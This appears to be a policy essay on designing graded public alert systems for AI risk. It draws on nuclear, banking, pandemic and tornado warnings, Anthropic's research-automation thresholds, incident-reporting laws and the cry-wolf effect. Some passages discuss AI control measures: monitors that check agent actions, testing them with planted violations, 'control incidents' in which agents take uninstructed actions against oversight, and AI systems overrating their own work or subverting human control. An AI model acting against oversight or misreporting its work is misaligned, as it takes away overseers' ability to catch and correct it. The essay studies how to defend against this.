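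In a test on ten reported incidents, the procedure led to five escalations, two alerts and three cases needing no international response. A campaign in which Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against targets in several countries led to escalation. An exposed database from Moltbook, an AI agent platform, led only to an alert, although researchers had obtained about 1.5 million access tokens from it. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no action, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

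People were able to work through the criteria in these trials, but the trials could not test whether their answers were right, because there was no independent verdict to compare them with. The ricin case also suggests that if assessors dismiss an incident whenever the role of AI is unconfirmed, they may dismiss serious ones in the first days, when an international warning would be most useful.

### A worked example of the Basel proposal

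Mehta sets safeguards with three scores. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. A is its autonomy and R its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. His imaginary model has C of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A of 0.70 and R of 0.15, and multiplying these gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed little about the model's tools, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these upper values and gets about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which moves the model above the example's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. A company that discloses more can therefore qualify for a lighter tier.

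The second score counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, and the model is 412 short. The company's own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the difference, and the contractors about 840. The third score, which measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, is 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. The coordinator isolates the model from most of the network, stops it from changing production software until an independent audit, and bars any expansion of its users or tools.

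Every threshold in the example is illustrative, and Mehta wants a pilot to set the real ones. More data would not fix a flaw in the definition of autonomy, however. The scale is relative to the industry's most autonomous model, so A stays the same if every model becomes twice as autonomous. The credit-to-GDP gap has a similar flaw, because the trend it is measured against rises during a long boom.

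This weakens Mehta's proposed Capability Surge Index, which tracks how fast the combined risk score of the leading companies is growing. The coordinator would use the index under guided discretion, as with the countercyclical buffer. If AI research automation made every leading model more autonomous at once, the index might barely rise. Mehta adds results from dangerous-capability tests and the rate of improvement on standard tasks, which should catch some of what the score misses, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be better.

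### Which parts are ready to use

A government could adopt the three immediate triggers from Gomez and colleagues now, after defining terms such as "expert-level help". Developers can often observe these events when they happen, and the government would not have to wait for casualties before acting. The institute's indicators would make a good watch list, but its levels need clearer boundaries. Mehta's rule that secrecy leads to stricter treatment is worth keeping even if his scores prove unworkable.

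All three are weaker on who would act. Gomez and colleagues leave institutional responsibilities to later work. Mehta suggests two agencies in the US Commerce Department to coordinate, but acknowledges that neither has the power to demand incident reports or enforce safeguards, so he proposes starting with a voluntary pilot.

None of the three has a level for the automation of AI research itself, although Mehta's index comes close. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds are more specific about this danger, but each company applies its thresholds to itself.

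### Building on China's emergency system

Zhang and colleagues start from institutions that already have the power to respond. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that applies the four phases to generative AI services and sorts incidents into four levels of severity.

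The proposal would require developers to set capability thresholds during the prevention phase and test for them regularly during monitoring. Crossing a threshold would trigger safeguards the developer had already announced. Developers would judge their own models, as they do in the United States, but regulators would make the policy compulsory. The researchers do not say which official would declare a national AI emergency.

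In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework that could serve as a model. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines" that can lead to limits on development or release. Current practice in China lags behind the framework. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations, and existing Chinese rules mostly concern content and ordinary security.

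Chinese regulators have acted on an AI risk without an alert scale. In early 2026 they restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. It had spread quickly through companies and local governments, and officials had warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far required reports of incidents instead of creating alert levels.

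| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

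The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and following a voluntary code is one way to show that they comply. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California can fine developers up to $1 million, and New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. These sums are small compared with OpenAI's annual revenue, which ETV Bharat put at about $40 billion in August.

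The definition of an incident matters more than whether the reporting deadline is 24 or 72 hours. Gomez and colleagues criticise the AI Act and the California law for generally requiring reports only after someone has confirmed harm. If thieves copy a dangerous model's weights, the developer may know that day, but the first injury could come months later in another country. The EU code handles this case better because a serious security breach is reportable in itself. Gomez and colleagues also criticise both laws for treating incidents one at a time, which can hide a pattern across companies.

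*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader trigger, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, its developer would explain in writing why the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. For instance, if the document claimed that the model could not help an amateur find software flaws, one credible demonstration that it could would count as an incident. Vague claims would be harder to contradict, so the agency would need to insist on precise ones. The proposal covers only publicly released models, which leaves out research automation inside a company.

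### What governments had adopted by December 2026

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a public alert scale for AI. China's four severity levels come closest, but they classify incidents at AI services and do not give the public a measure of the overall danger.

On 16 October, three US federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They also define near misses and recommend that organisations score incidents by severity. An agent that breaks the rules because an attacker tricked it does not count as acting without instructions, so such a case would need a separate category.

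President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI, created a Super Intelligence Force that month. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that its leader had been chosen. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that the force had begun work and had told AI companies to report incidents.

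The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government's role should be, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will also review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Its report, due around February 2027, goes to the president and his chief of staff.

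The force could recommend an alert scale, but its reported charter does not mention one. Officials said the force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The government can extend the force's work beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency.

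## How the thresholds were set and how early they fired

Anyone designing a graded alert system for AI has to decide what to measure, who will measure it and how firmly the result should bind officials. The table compares these choices across earlier systems and the AI developers' own scales. Lead time is the time between the warning and the harm.

| System | What is measured | Who measures | Rule or judgment | Who declares | What follows automatically | Typical lead time |
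|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency classes | Barriers, doses and events at the plant | Plant operators | Mostly rule | The plant | Calls to the state and county within 15 minutes | Minutes to hours before a release, by design |
| Missile warning | Heat from launches, radar tracks | Military officers | Judgment | Officers, in stages | Some precautions to protect forces | About 30 minutes at most |
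| US terror colours | Intelligence about plots | Federal officials | Judgment | Attorney general, later the homeland security secretary | Protective measures at federal agencies | Unknown |
| Flu phases, 2009 | Spread between people | Governments and WHO | Mostly rule | WHO's director-general | Vaccine contracts in some countries | None for spread: phase 6 came seven weeks after laboratories matched the virus |
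| WHO emergencies | Seriousness and international spread | Governments and WHO | Judgment | WHO's director-general | Non-binding recommendations | None: 2 to 350 days after the outbreak came to light |
| US bank capital triggers | Capital ratios | Banks and supervisors | Rule | Nobody, since the ratios set the category | Limits on growth and dividends, then closure | Under six months for nearly half the banks that failed |
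| Countercyclical buffer | Credit compared with GDP | National authorities | Guided discretion | National authorities | More capital, within 12 months | Two to five years |
| Bank of England stages | Seven aspects of a firm | Supervisors | Judgment | Supervisors | A review of how they supervise the firm | Unknown, because the stages are secret |
| Volcano levels | Earthquakes, swelling ground, gas | Observatories | Judgment | Observatories | Usually nothing | Ten days at Pinatubo, none for 78% of eruptions studied |
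| AI developers' thresholds | A model's abilities | The developer | Judgment, using written definitions | The developer's executives | Safeguards the developer chose | Unknown |

The buffer's indicator moves years before a crisis, but officials are allowed to depart from it. The capital triggers that bind American supervisors tightly fire late because capital falls late. This trade-off probably arises because early signs are often wrong, which makes legislators reluctant to bind officials to them. By the time a sign is reliable enough for a binding rule, much of the damage may be done. Nuclear plants have fairly strict rules that still give warning before the harm, because engineers know the order in which the barriers tend to fail, though the warning may come only hours ahead.

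Nuclear engineers set their thresholds by working backwards from a radiation dose at which authorities would consider evacuation. The Basel Committee fitted its thresholds partly to past banking crises. WHO's flu planners used stages of spread, which officials could observe but which did not correspond to any particular amount of harm.

AI developers have no past cases on which to base thresholds and no agreed measure equivalent to radiation dose. CSET warns that extreme forms of an AI "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Tying a drastic response to a single number would therefore be unwise. But a badly chosen threshold does little harm if crossing it triggers only a minor step.

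### Measuring the danger or the defences

The flu phases measured the spread of a virus, while the nuclear barrier table measures the state of the defences against a release of radiation. Staff can inspect these defences before any release and test them in exercises.

A bank's capital is also a defence, but measures of it can mislead, as Silicon Valley Bank's ratios did by leaving out its losses on bonds. A danger can also bypass an intact defence, so nuclear operators check radiation doses as well as barriers.

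Anthropic has begun to publish both kinds of measure for AI research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. Of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The monitoring system also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

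These figures measure how much the monitors examine, not how much they catch. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw, since it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position. Testers could measure the defence better by planting violations and counting how many the monitors catch. The share of research computing power devoted to safety, about 6% in one week of July, is a poorer measure because, as Anthropic itself points out, safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

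### One indicator or several

Suppose a danger has a 2% chance of arising in any year. A test catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly gives an alarm in 10% of the years without the danger. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. In 1,000 such years, the danger arises in 20 and the test catches 18 of them. It also gives 98 false alarms in the other 980 years. The chance that an alarm is true is

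18 / (18 + 98) = 15.5%.

The test is fairly accurate, but about five in six of its alarms are false because the danger is rare. A second, equally accurate test changes the result if its errors are independent of the first test's.

| When officials count an alarm | True alarms, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only test is positive | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
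| Both tests are positive | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Either test is positive | 19.8 | 186.2 | 10% |

Requiring both tests to be positive makes an alarm four times as credible but nearly doubles the misses, from 2 to 3.8. Requiring only one positive test almost eliminates misses but produces far more false alarms.

With a ladder, officials can respond to the results in stages. After one positive test, the chance of real danger is 15.5%. Under the cost-loss rule, this justifies any step that costs less than 15.5% of the loss it would avert, such as tightening security while the second test runs. If the second test is also positive, the chance rises to 62%, and the limit on justified costs rises with it. If the second test is negative, the chance returns to 2% and officials can relax the precautions. American missile-warning officers did something similar when they held brief conferences about satellite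 alarms and looked to radar for confirmation.

A second test helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it still catches 90% of true cases but repeats half of the first test's false alarms. Then 49 false alarms remain instead of 9.8, and only 25% of the alarms raised by both tests are true.

Shared errors are a problem for measures of AI research automation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If AI systems write needlessly long code and overrate their own work, both the volume of code and the company's estimate of AI's share of research could rise without a matching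 gain in progress.

Test scores for finished models are a more independent check because they measure the result of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes other indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. Spending and time records can also be wrong, but an AI system's opinion of its own work is unlikely to distort them.

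### Who has to prove what

The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. California's law generally requires a report only after harm has occurred, while American reactor licensing requires evidence of safety in advance. Anthropic followed the reactor approach in 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Critics of such precaution say that it gives up the benefits of new technology and fails a cost-benefit analysis. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, reply that the analysis can favour acting early when a risk grows exponentially, because delay multiplies the harm while the costs of early measures often grow only additively. They suggest, for example, that officials might tighten safety standards in response to interim results from adversarial tests.

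The argument is persuasive for measures such as extra monitoring but weaker for stopping a major training run, because the benefits of AI progress may also compound. A developer could reasonably be required to prove safety before skipping a minor precaution, but a burdensome one needs either stronger evidence of danger or a much larger potential loss to justify it.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for raising an alarm before harm occurs. There must be little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm without action, and no single party that can see both the source of the risk and the harm. AI research automation may meet the conditions on time and visibility, but nobody can yet show that severe harm is highly probable. Requiring a high probability also seems too strict, because a 2% chance can justify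 action if the loss is large enough, as with the flood boards.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much the burden of proof matters. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be "plausibly" due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The word "plausibly" means that attributing an acceleration to AI takes little proof, but someone still has to show that progress has reached that rate or is expected to.

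In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

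In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's later estimate, based on test scores, that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy. An estimate of 1.9 would not be enough for critics if they had to show that progress had doubled, but Anthropic could not rule out a doubling if the burden were on the company, because 2 is well inside the interval.

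Putting the burden on the developer would set off the alarm early. If the interval stayed as wide relative to the estimate, its upper end would pass 2 once the estimate reached about 1.4. Many such alarms might be premature, but the developer would have a reason to narrow the interval by collecting better data. METR (2026) had found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions.

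An early alarm does little harm if the response is modest. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that by the time Anthropic crosses the threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its AI development. Both measures are worthwhile at a speed-up of 1.9, and a company that took them slightly too early would lose little.

### A ladder for AI-led research

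The share of AI research led by AI is one possible indicator for a public ladder. Anthropic rates tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26% of its research was at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

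IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Because Anthropic used its own product to measure what that product does, a public alert ladder should also have outsiders rate a sample of the tasks. They could start from Epoch AI's taxonomy of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5.

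The levels and requirements below are invented for illustration.

| Level | Share of research led by AI | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | The company publishes the share every month and lets outsiders re-rate a sample of tasks |
| Middle | 30% | The company informs the government, gives outside evaluators permanent access and tests its monitors with planted violations |
| High | 60% | The company starts no large training run until the evaluators agree that people can still oversee the research |

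A company's level on the ladder could also depend on the state of its defences. For example, a company would move up one level if its monitors missed more than a tenth of the planted violations. The burden of proof would also change with the level. At the low level, the government could obtain the data without showing any danger, and at the high level, the company would have to show that its oversight worked.

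The share is a limited indicator because AI could lead thousands of routine tasks while people still made the few decisions that mattered most. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's assessment, as saying that it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Officials should therefore consider the share alongside how quickly finished models are improving.

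The time between levels depends on how the share grows. If it doubles every T months, the time from share a to share b is

T × log₂(b / a).

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months implies a doubling time of at most about 1.3 months. A share can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%, but two measurements aren't enough to tell when growth will slow. The table compares three possible paths, taking February's figure as exactly 1%. On the S-curve, the ratio of AI-led work to other work grows by a constant percentage each month.

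| Assumed path | From 10% to 30% | From 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.8 months | 7.2 months |
| S-curve | 2.3 months | 2.1 months |
| Constant doubling | 2.0 months | 1.3 months |

The share would reach 60% in about April 2027 if it grew linearly, or in October 2026 if it kept doubling at a constant rate. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, which is closer to the linear estimate.

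METR's assessment took 11 weeks. On the S-curve, an assessment that began at 30% would end after the share had passed 60%. Evaluators already working inside the company could respond faster, because they would know the data and would not have to negotiate access first. Anthropic has promised to bring in such evaluators. A forecast could also trigger an alert level, as an emergency director at a nuclear plant should declare an emergency when the plant is about to cross a threshold.

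Alerts can also respond to the rate of change. Gomez and colleagues recommend this for harms that are always present to some degree, such as psychological harm from chatbots, because an abnormal increase is more informative than the harm's existence. For AI research, a rise of more than ten percentage points in three months could trigger the middle level even if the share were still below 30%. Anthropic's share rose by about 25 points in six months, so it must have risen by more than ten in at least one three-month half of that period. The public learned of the increase only in September, when Anthropic published the index, so even this trigger would have given a timely warning only if the data had been disclosed earlier.

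## False alarms and reluctance to declare

Officials often delay raising an alert because they fear that if nothing happens, people will ignore the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have tested it mainly on American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. The effect is probably real but fairly small. Officials have stronger reasons to wait, most of which concern blame.

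### How the public responds

The most worrying evidence comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), an analysis of more than 20,000 tornadoes that struck the United States between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for differences such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had, they estimated that deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But the casualty records do not show whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons.

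For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched their answers to local tornado warning records. In the average participant's county, about 87% of warnings had been false alarms, but participants guessed 39%. The local false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had taken precautions after a warning. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones. In an earlier telephone survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues discuss, participants also misjudged the local rate, but those who lived with more false alarms were less likely to take precautions. People may therefore learn from experience without estimating the rate accurately.

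Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had 2,000 UK residents play through ten imaginary seasons. Players received 500 points each season, which they would lose if the weather turned extreme, and could bid for protection after seeing a forecast. One group had accurate forecasts, with false alarms in 13% of the first nine seasons. Another had false alarms in 48%. In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast. After a warning, the first group bid 330 points on average and the second bid 305, about 8% less. Players who had experienced many missed alarms bid 349. The probability stated in the forecast influenced bids more than any of this past experience.

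Evidence from Japan is mixed. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) studied 127 municipalities hit by floods in 2018 and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where false alarms were more common. However, it used only four false-alarm rates, one for each prefecture, and took them from the flood itself. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region. People who thought false alarms were frequent were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood did not come. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 people in Chiba during a storm in 2023, found no significant effect.

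Missed events also damage trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the tornado warning system often gave false alarms or missed tornadoes trusted the weather service less and were less willing to act on a hypothetical warning. An agency that stays silent to avoid false alarms may therefore still lose public trust.

The cause of a false alarm probably matters as well. In Carnation, Washington, where the emergency siren has repeatedly sounded false alarms, a resident told the magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. That delay could be fatal. Still, if frequent false alarms weaken the response to a warning by 8%, as in the British experiment, the warning keeps 92% of its effect, all of which is lost if nobody issues it.

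### How officials and companies respond

Agencies react to false alarms by changing their thresholds. After 2012 American forecasters tried harder to avoid false tornado warnings, and Lim and colleagues report that false alarms became less common. But forecasters also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less notice of them. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said forecasters' skill had not changed and they were using "a higher threshold for warning". Simmons defended the change because of his findings on deaths. His comparison of false-alarm rates cannot show whether the change saved lives, because that depends on how many people died in the extra tornadoes that forecasters missed.

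LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had 354 people play an official who decides each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer. Participants followed the advice less often when 68% of the computer's recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Cutting false alarms slightly below the usual rate brought no significant benefit, and a very low rate led to worse decisions. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow advice.

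None of these studies examined companies, which would be the main audience for an AI alert. A household that shelters from a tornado loses an hour, whereas a developer that stops a training run may lose weeks while its competitors continue. The developer also has staff who can examine the evidence and lawyers who can challenge an order. After two false alarms that interrupted its work, it would be more likely to contest a third alert than to ignore it.

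### Why officials wait

A declaration causes immediate losses, and everyone knows who ordered it. An evacuated town loses a week's trade, but nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra later found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

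A short calculation shows how blame can raise an official's threshold. Let F be the blame the official expects for a false alarm, M the blame for a miss and p the probability of harm. If a correct alarm brings no blame, declaring costs the official (1 − p) × F on average, and waiting costs p × M. Declaring is safer for the official when

p > F / (F + M).

The figures below are invented. Suppose that in every row the public would benefit from action at any probability above 2%, as with the flood boards.

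| Who takes the blame | F | M | The official declares above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official alone answers for a miss | 3 | 30 | 9% |
| Five bodies share the blame for a miss | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Five bodies share it, and a successful alarm looks false | 3 | 6 | 50% |

In the last row, the precautions prevent the harm, so the official is blamed for a false alarm whether or not the threat was real, and the threshold becomes F / M. An official who waits until the probability reaches 33% or 50% may still be honest, because early evidence is usually vague enough that waiting for one more test seems reasonable each time.

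Bank supervisors, whose delays GAO documented in 1991, have the same incentives. The economists Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s and found that governments were much less likely to take over or close a failing bank before an election than after one. Elections have little to do with whether a bank is solvent, so the timing is fairly direct evidence that politics delayed the decision. Closing a bank also draws attention to the years in which its supervisor let it grow. A government that declared an alert over AI research would face similar questions about what it had permitted until then.

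### Declaring too readily

The same incentives can also produce too many alarms. If other people bear the burden of the precautions, F might fall to 0.3. With M still at 30, the official would declare at any probability above 1%, although action is worthwhile only above 2%. Excessive alarms are most likely soon after a disaster, when no official wants to miss the next one. This may help explain why the American terror alert level never fell below yellow.

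Officials may also want the powers that come with an emergency. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that fear of AI could lead governors and federal officials to claim such powers before any emergency exists. Many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks but cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. They often let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. After governors used emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

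The institute wants states to set limits on AI emergency declarations in advance. To declare an emergency, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. A company's internal warning would not be enough without outside scrutiny. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each later renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers that apply to AI and exclude the most sweeping ones.

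These are sensible limits on the power to seize property or close a business. The requirement for independent findings is harder to reconcile with a fast response, although the institute says its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours. Outside assessments such as METR's take weeks, and the institute's example of a suitable finding, an AI system disrupting the power grid, would come only after the harm. A government could avoid much of this conflict by applying the limits to coercive powers and letting officials declare a low alert on weaker evidence, since a low alert mainly brings in information.

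Independent confirmation would also protect against political and commercial misuse. A government could time an alert to help itself in an election, as critics suspected had happened with the terror warnings in 2004, or use one to punish a company it disliked. A leading developer might welcome an alarm that halted its rivals' research.

### Automatic triggers and a low first level

To compare the remedies, suppose no harm has occurred, but a developer tells the government that AI systems now lead most of its research, that its progress may have doubled in speed, and that it is unsure whether its monitors still catch violations.

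An automatic trigger would reduce the blame for a false alarm, because the official could point to the rule. Nuclear operators and American bank supervisors already have this protection. To avoid a repeat of the 2009 vaccine contracts, though, the developer's warning should trigger only a minor measure. It could, for example, oblige the company to give outside evaluators access within 48 hours without a minister's decision, though stopping a training run should still require one.

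A low first level also makes it easier to declare. If it cut F from 3 to 0.3 in the example with five bodies, the official's threshold would fall from 33% to about 5%. The missile-warning officers' first-stage conferences worked this way, but WHO's director-general still lacks an equivalent. A lower level can also provide some protection when officials fail to issue the higher one. *Tornadoes Without Warning* (Ellis, Corey and colleagues, 2026) examines a tornado that struck Knox County, Tennessee, in August 2023 without a tornado warning, although residents had received a lower-level tornado watch and a series of severe thunderstorm warnings.

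Frequent low-level alerts can also weaken people's response. In 2014 Japan's government told local officials to issue evacuation advisories early without worrying about false alarms. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment testing this policy, in which frequent advisories increased evacuation at first, but the benefit faded and participants began to treat the lack of an advisory as a reason to stay. Alerts may lose force even when the danger is real. *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response* tracked 580,000 devices during Chile's wildfires of February 2024 and found that the first messages prompted people to leave at once, while later ones had less effect. Some of that decline may have occurred because those who could leave had already gone.

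For the AI warning, the government could declare the lowest level on the day the developer reported, on the company's word alone. It would tell the relevant agencies and ask other developers whether they saw the same signs. It should also make clear that the absence of an alert does not mean a company's research is safe, since officials would know little about developers that had not reported.

### Separate assessors and published reasons

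Officials who assess a danger have less reason to distort their findings when others handle the response, as Hart and Goldwater wanted for missile warnings. But this separation does not ensure that anyone acts, as the Armero disaster showed. It can even make delay more likely, because it adds another body to share the blame if a danger is missed. This may help explain Edge and Liang's finding that multi-agency committees were less likely to use the bank buffer.

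A government could counter reluctance to declare an alert by keeping a dated record of warnings and decisions. A technical body such as the UK's AI Security Institute would assess the developer's warning and send a named minister a written estimate of the probability of serious harm. The minister would then have a few days to declare an alert or record the reasons for not doing so. If harm followed, the record would show that the minister had received the warning and how they had responded.

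Publishing the reasons for a decision lets outsiders judge it, as they could with WHO's 2022 mpox declaration. According to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), openness can also reduce scepticism and strengthen trust in the agency. But reasons given without probabilities may achieve less than officials expect. In the experiments reported in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, people were more likely to act when they saw a probability than when they received only a recommendation. Giving them both kept most of the benefits of each. A follow-up found little evidence that explaining how the risks led to the recommendation could replace the probability. A duty to give reasons also does little to constrain officials if nobody judges those reasons, as the countercyclical buffer shows.

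For AI, the government should publish the minister's decision with a probability and a time frame, such as a 10% chance of a serious loss of control within six months. Much of the evidence would be commercially secret, and news that one company was close to automating its research might encourage rivals to hurry. The government could publish that estimate without naming the company and give the full evidence to a legislative committee.

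### Expiry dates and compensation

An expiry date makes officials justify an alert again instead of leaving it in place because lowering it feels risky. This works poorly when the official who declared the emergency can renew it alone. American presidents must renew national emergencies every year but can do it without a vote in Congress, and they have kept one over Iran in force since 1979. The Cato Institute's proposal to require a new vote for each renewal addresses this weakness.

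Officials also need a quick way to retract a mistaken alert. Down To Earth's *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires* reports that a correction reached people in Los Angeles 22 minutes after a false alert in January 2025, although technical faults then caused more false alerts. In Ontario in January 2020, officials took 108 minutes to correct an alert a duty officer sent in error.

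The low alert over the developer's research could lapse after 30 days unless the evaluators found reason to continue it. If they found that the monitors worked, the government could end the alert sooner. The 30-day period should pause if the developer withheld data. Otherwise, the developer could end the alert by delaying the evaluation.

All of these remedies depend on someone reporting the danger, and those who report often suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries barred travellers from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for detecting the variant quickly. By contrast, the US government pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys to control avian flu, but generally not for birds the virus has already killed, so farmers lose less by reporting early.

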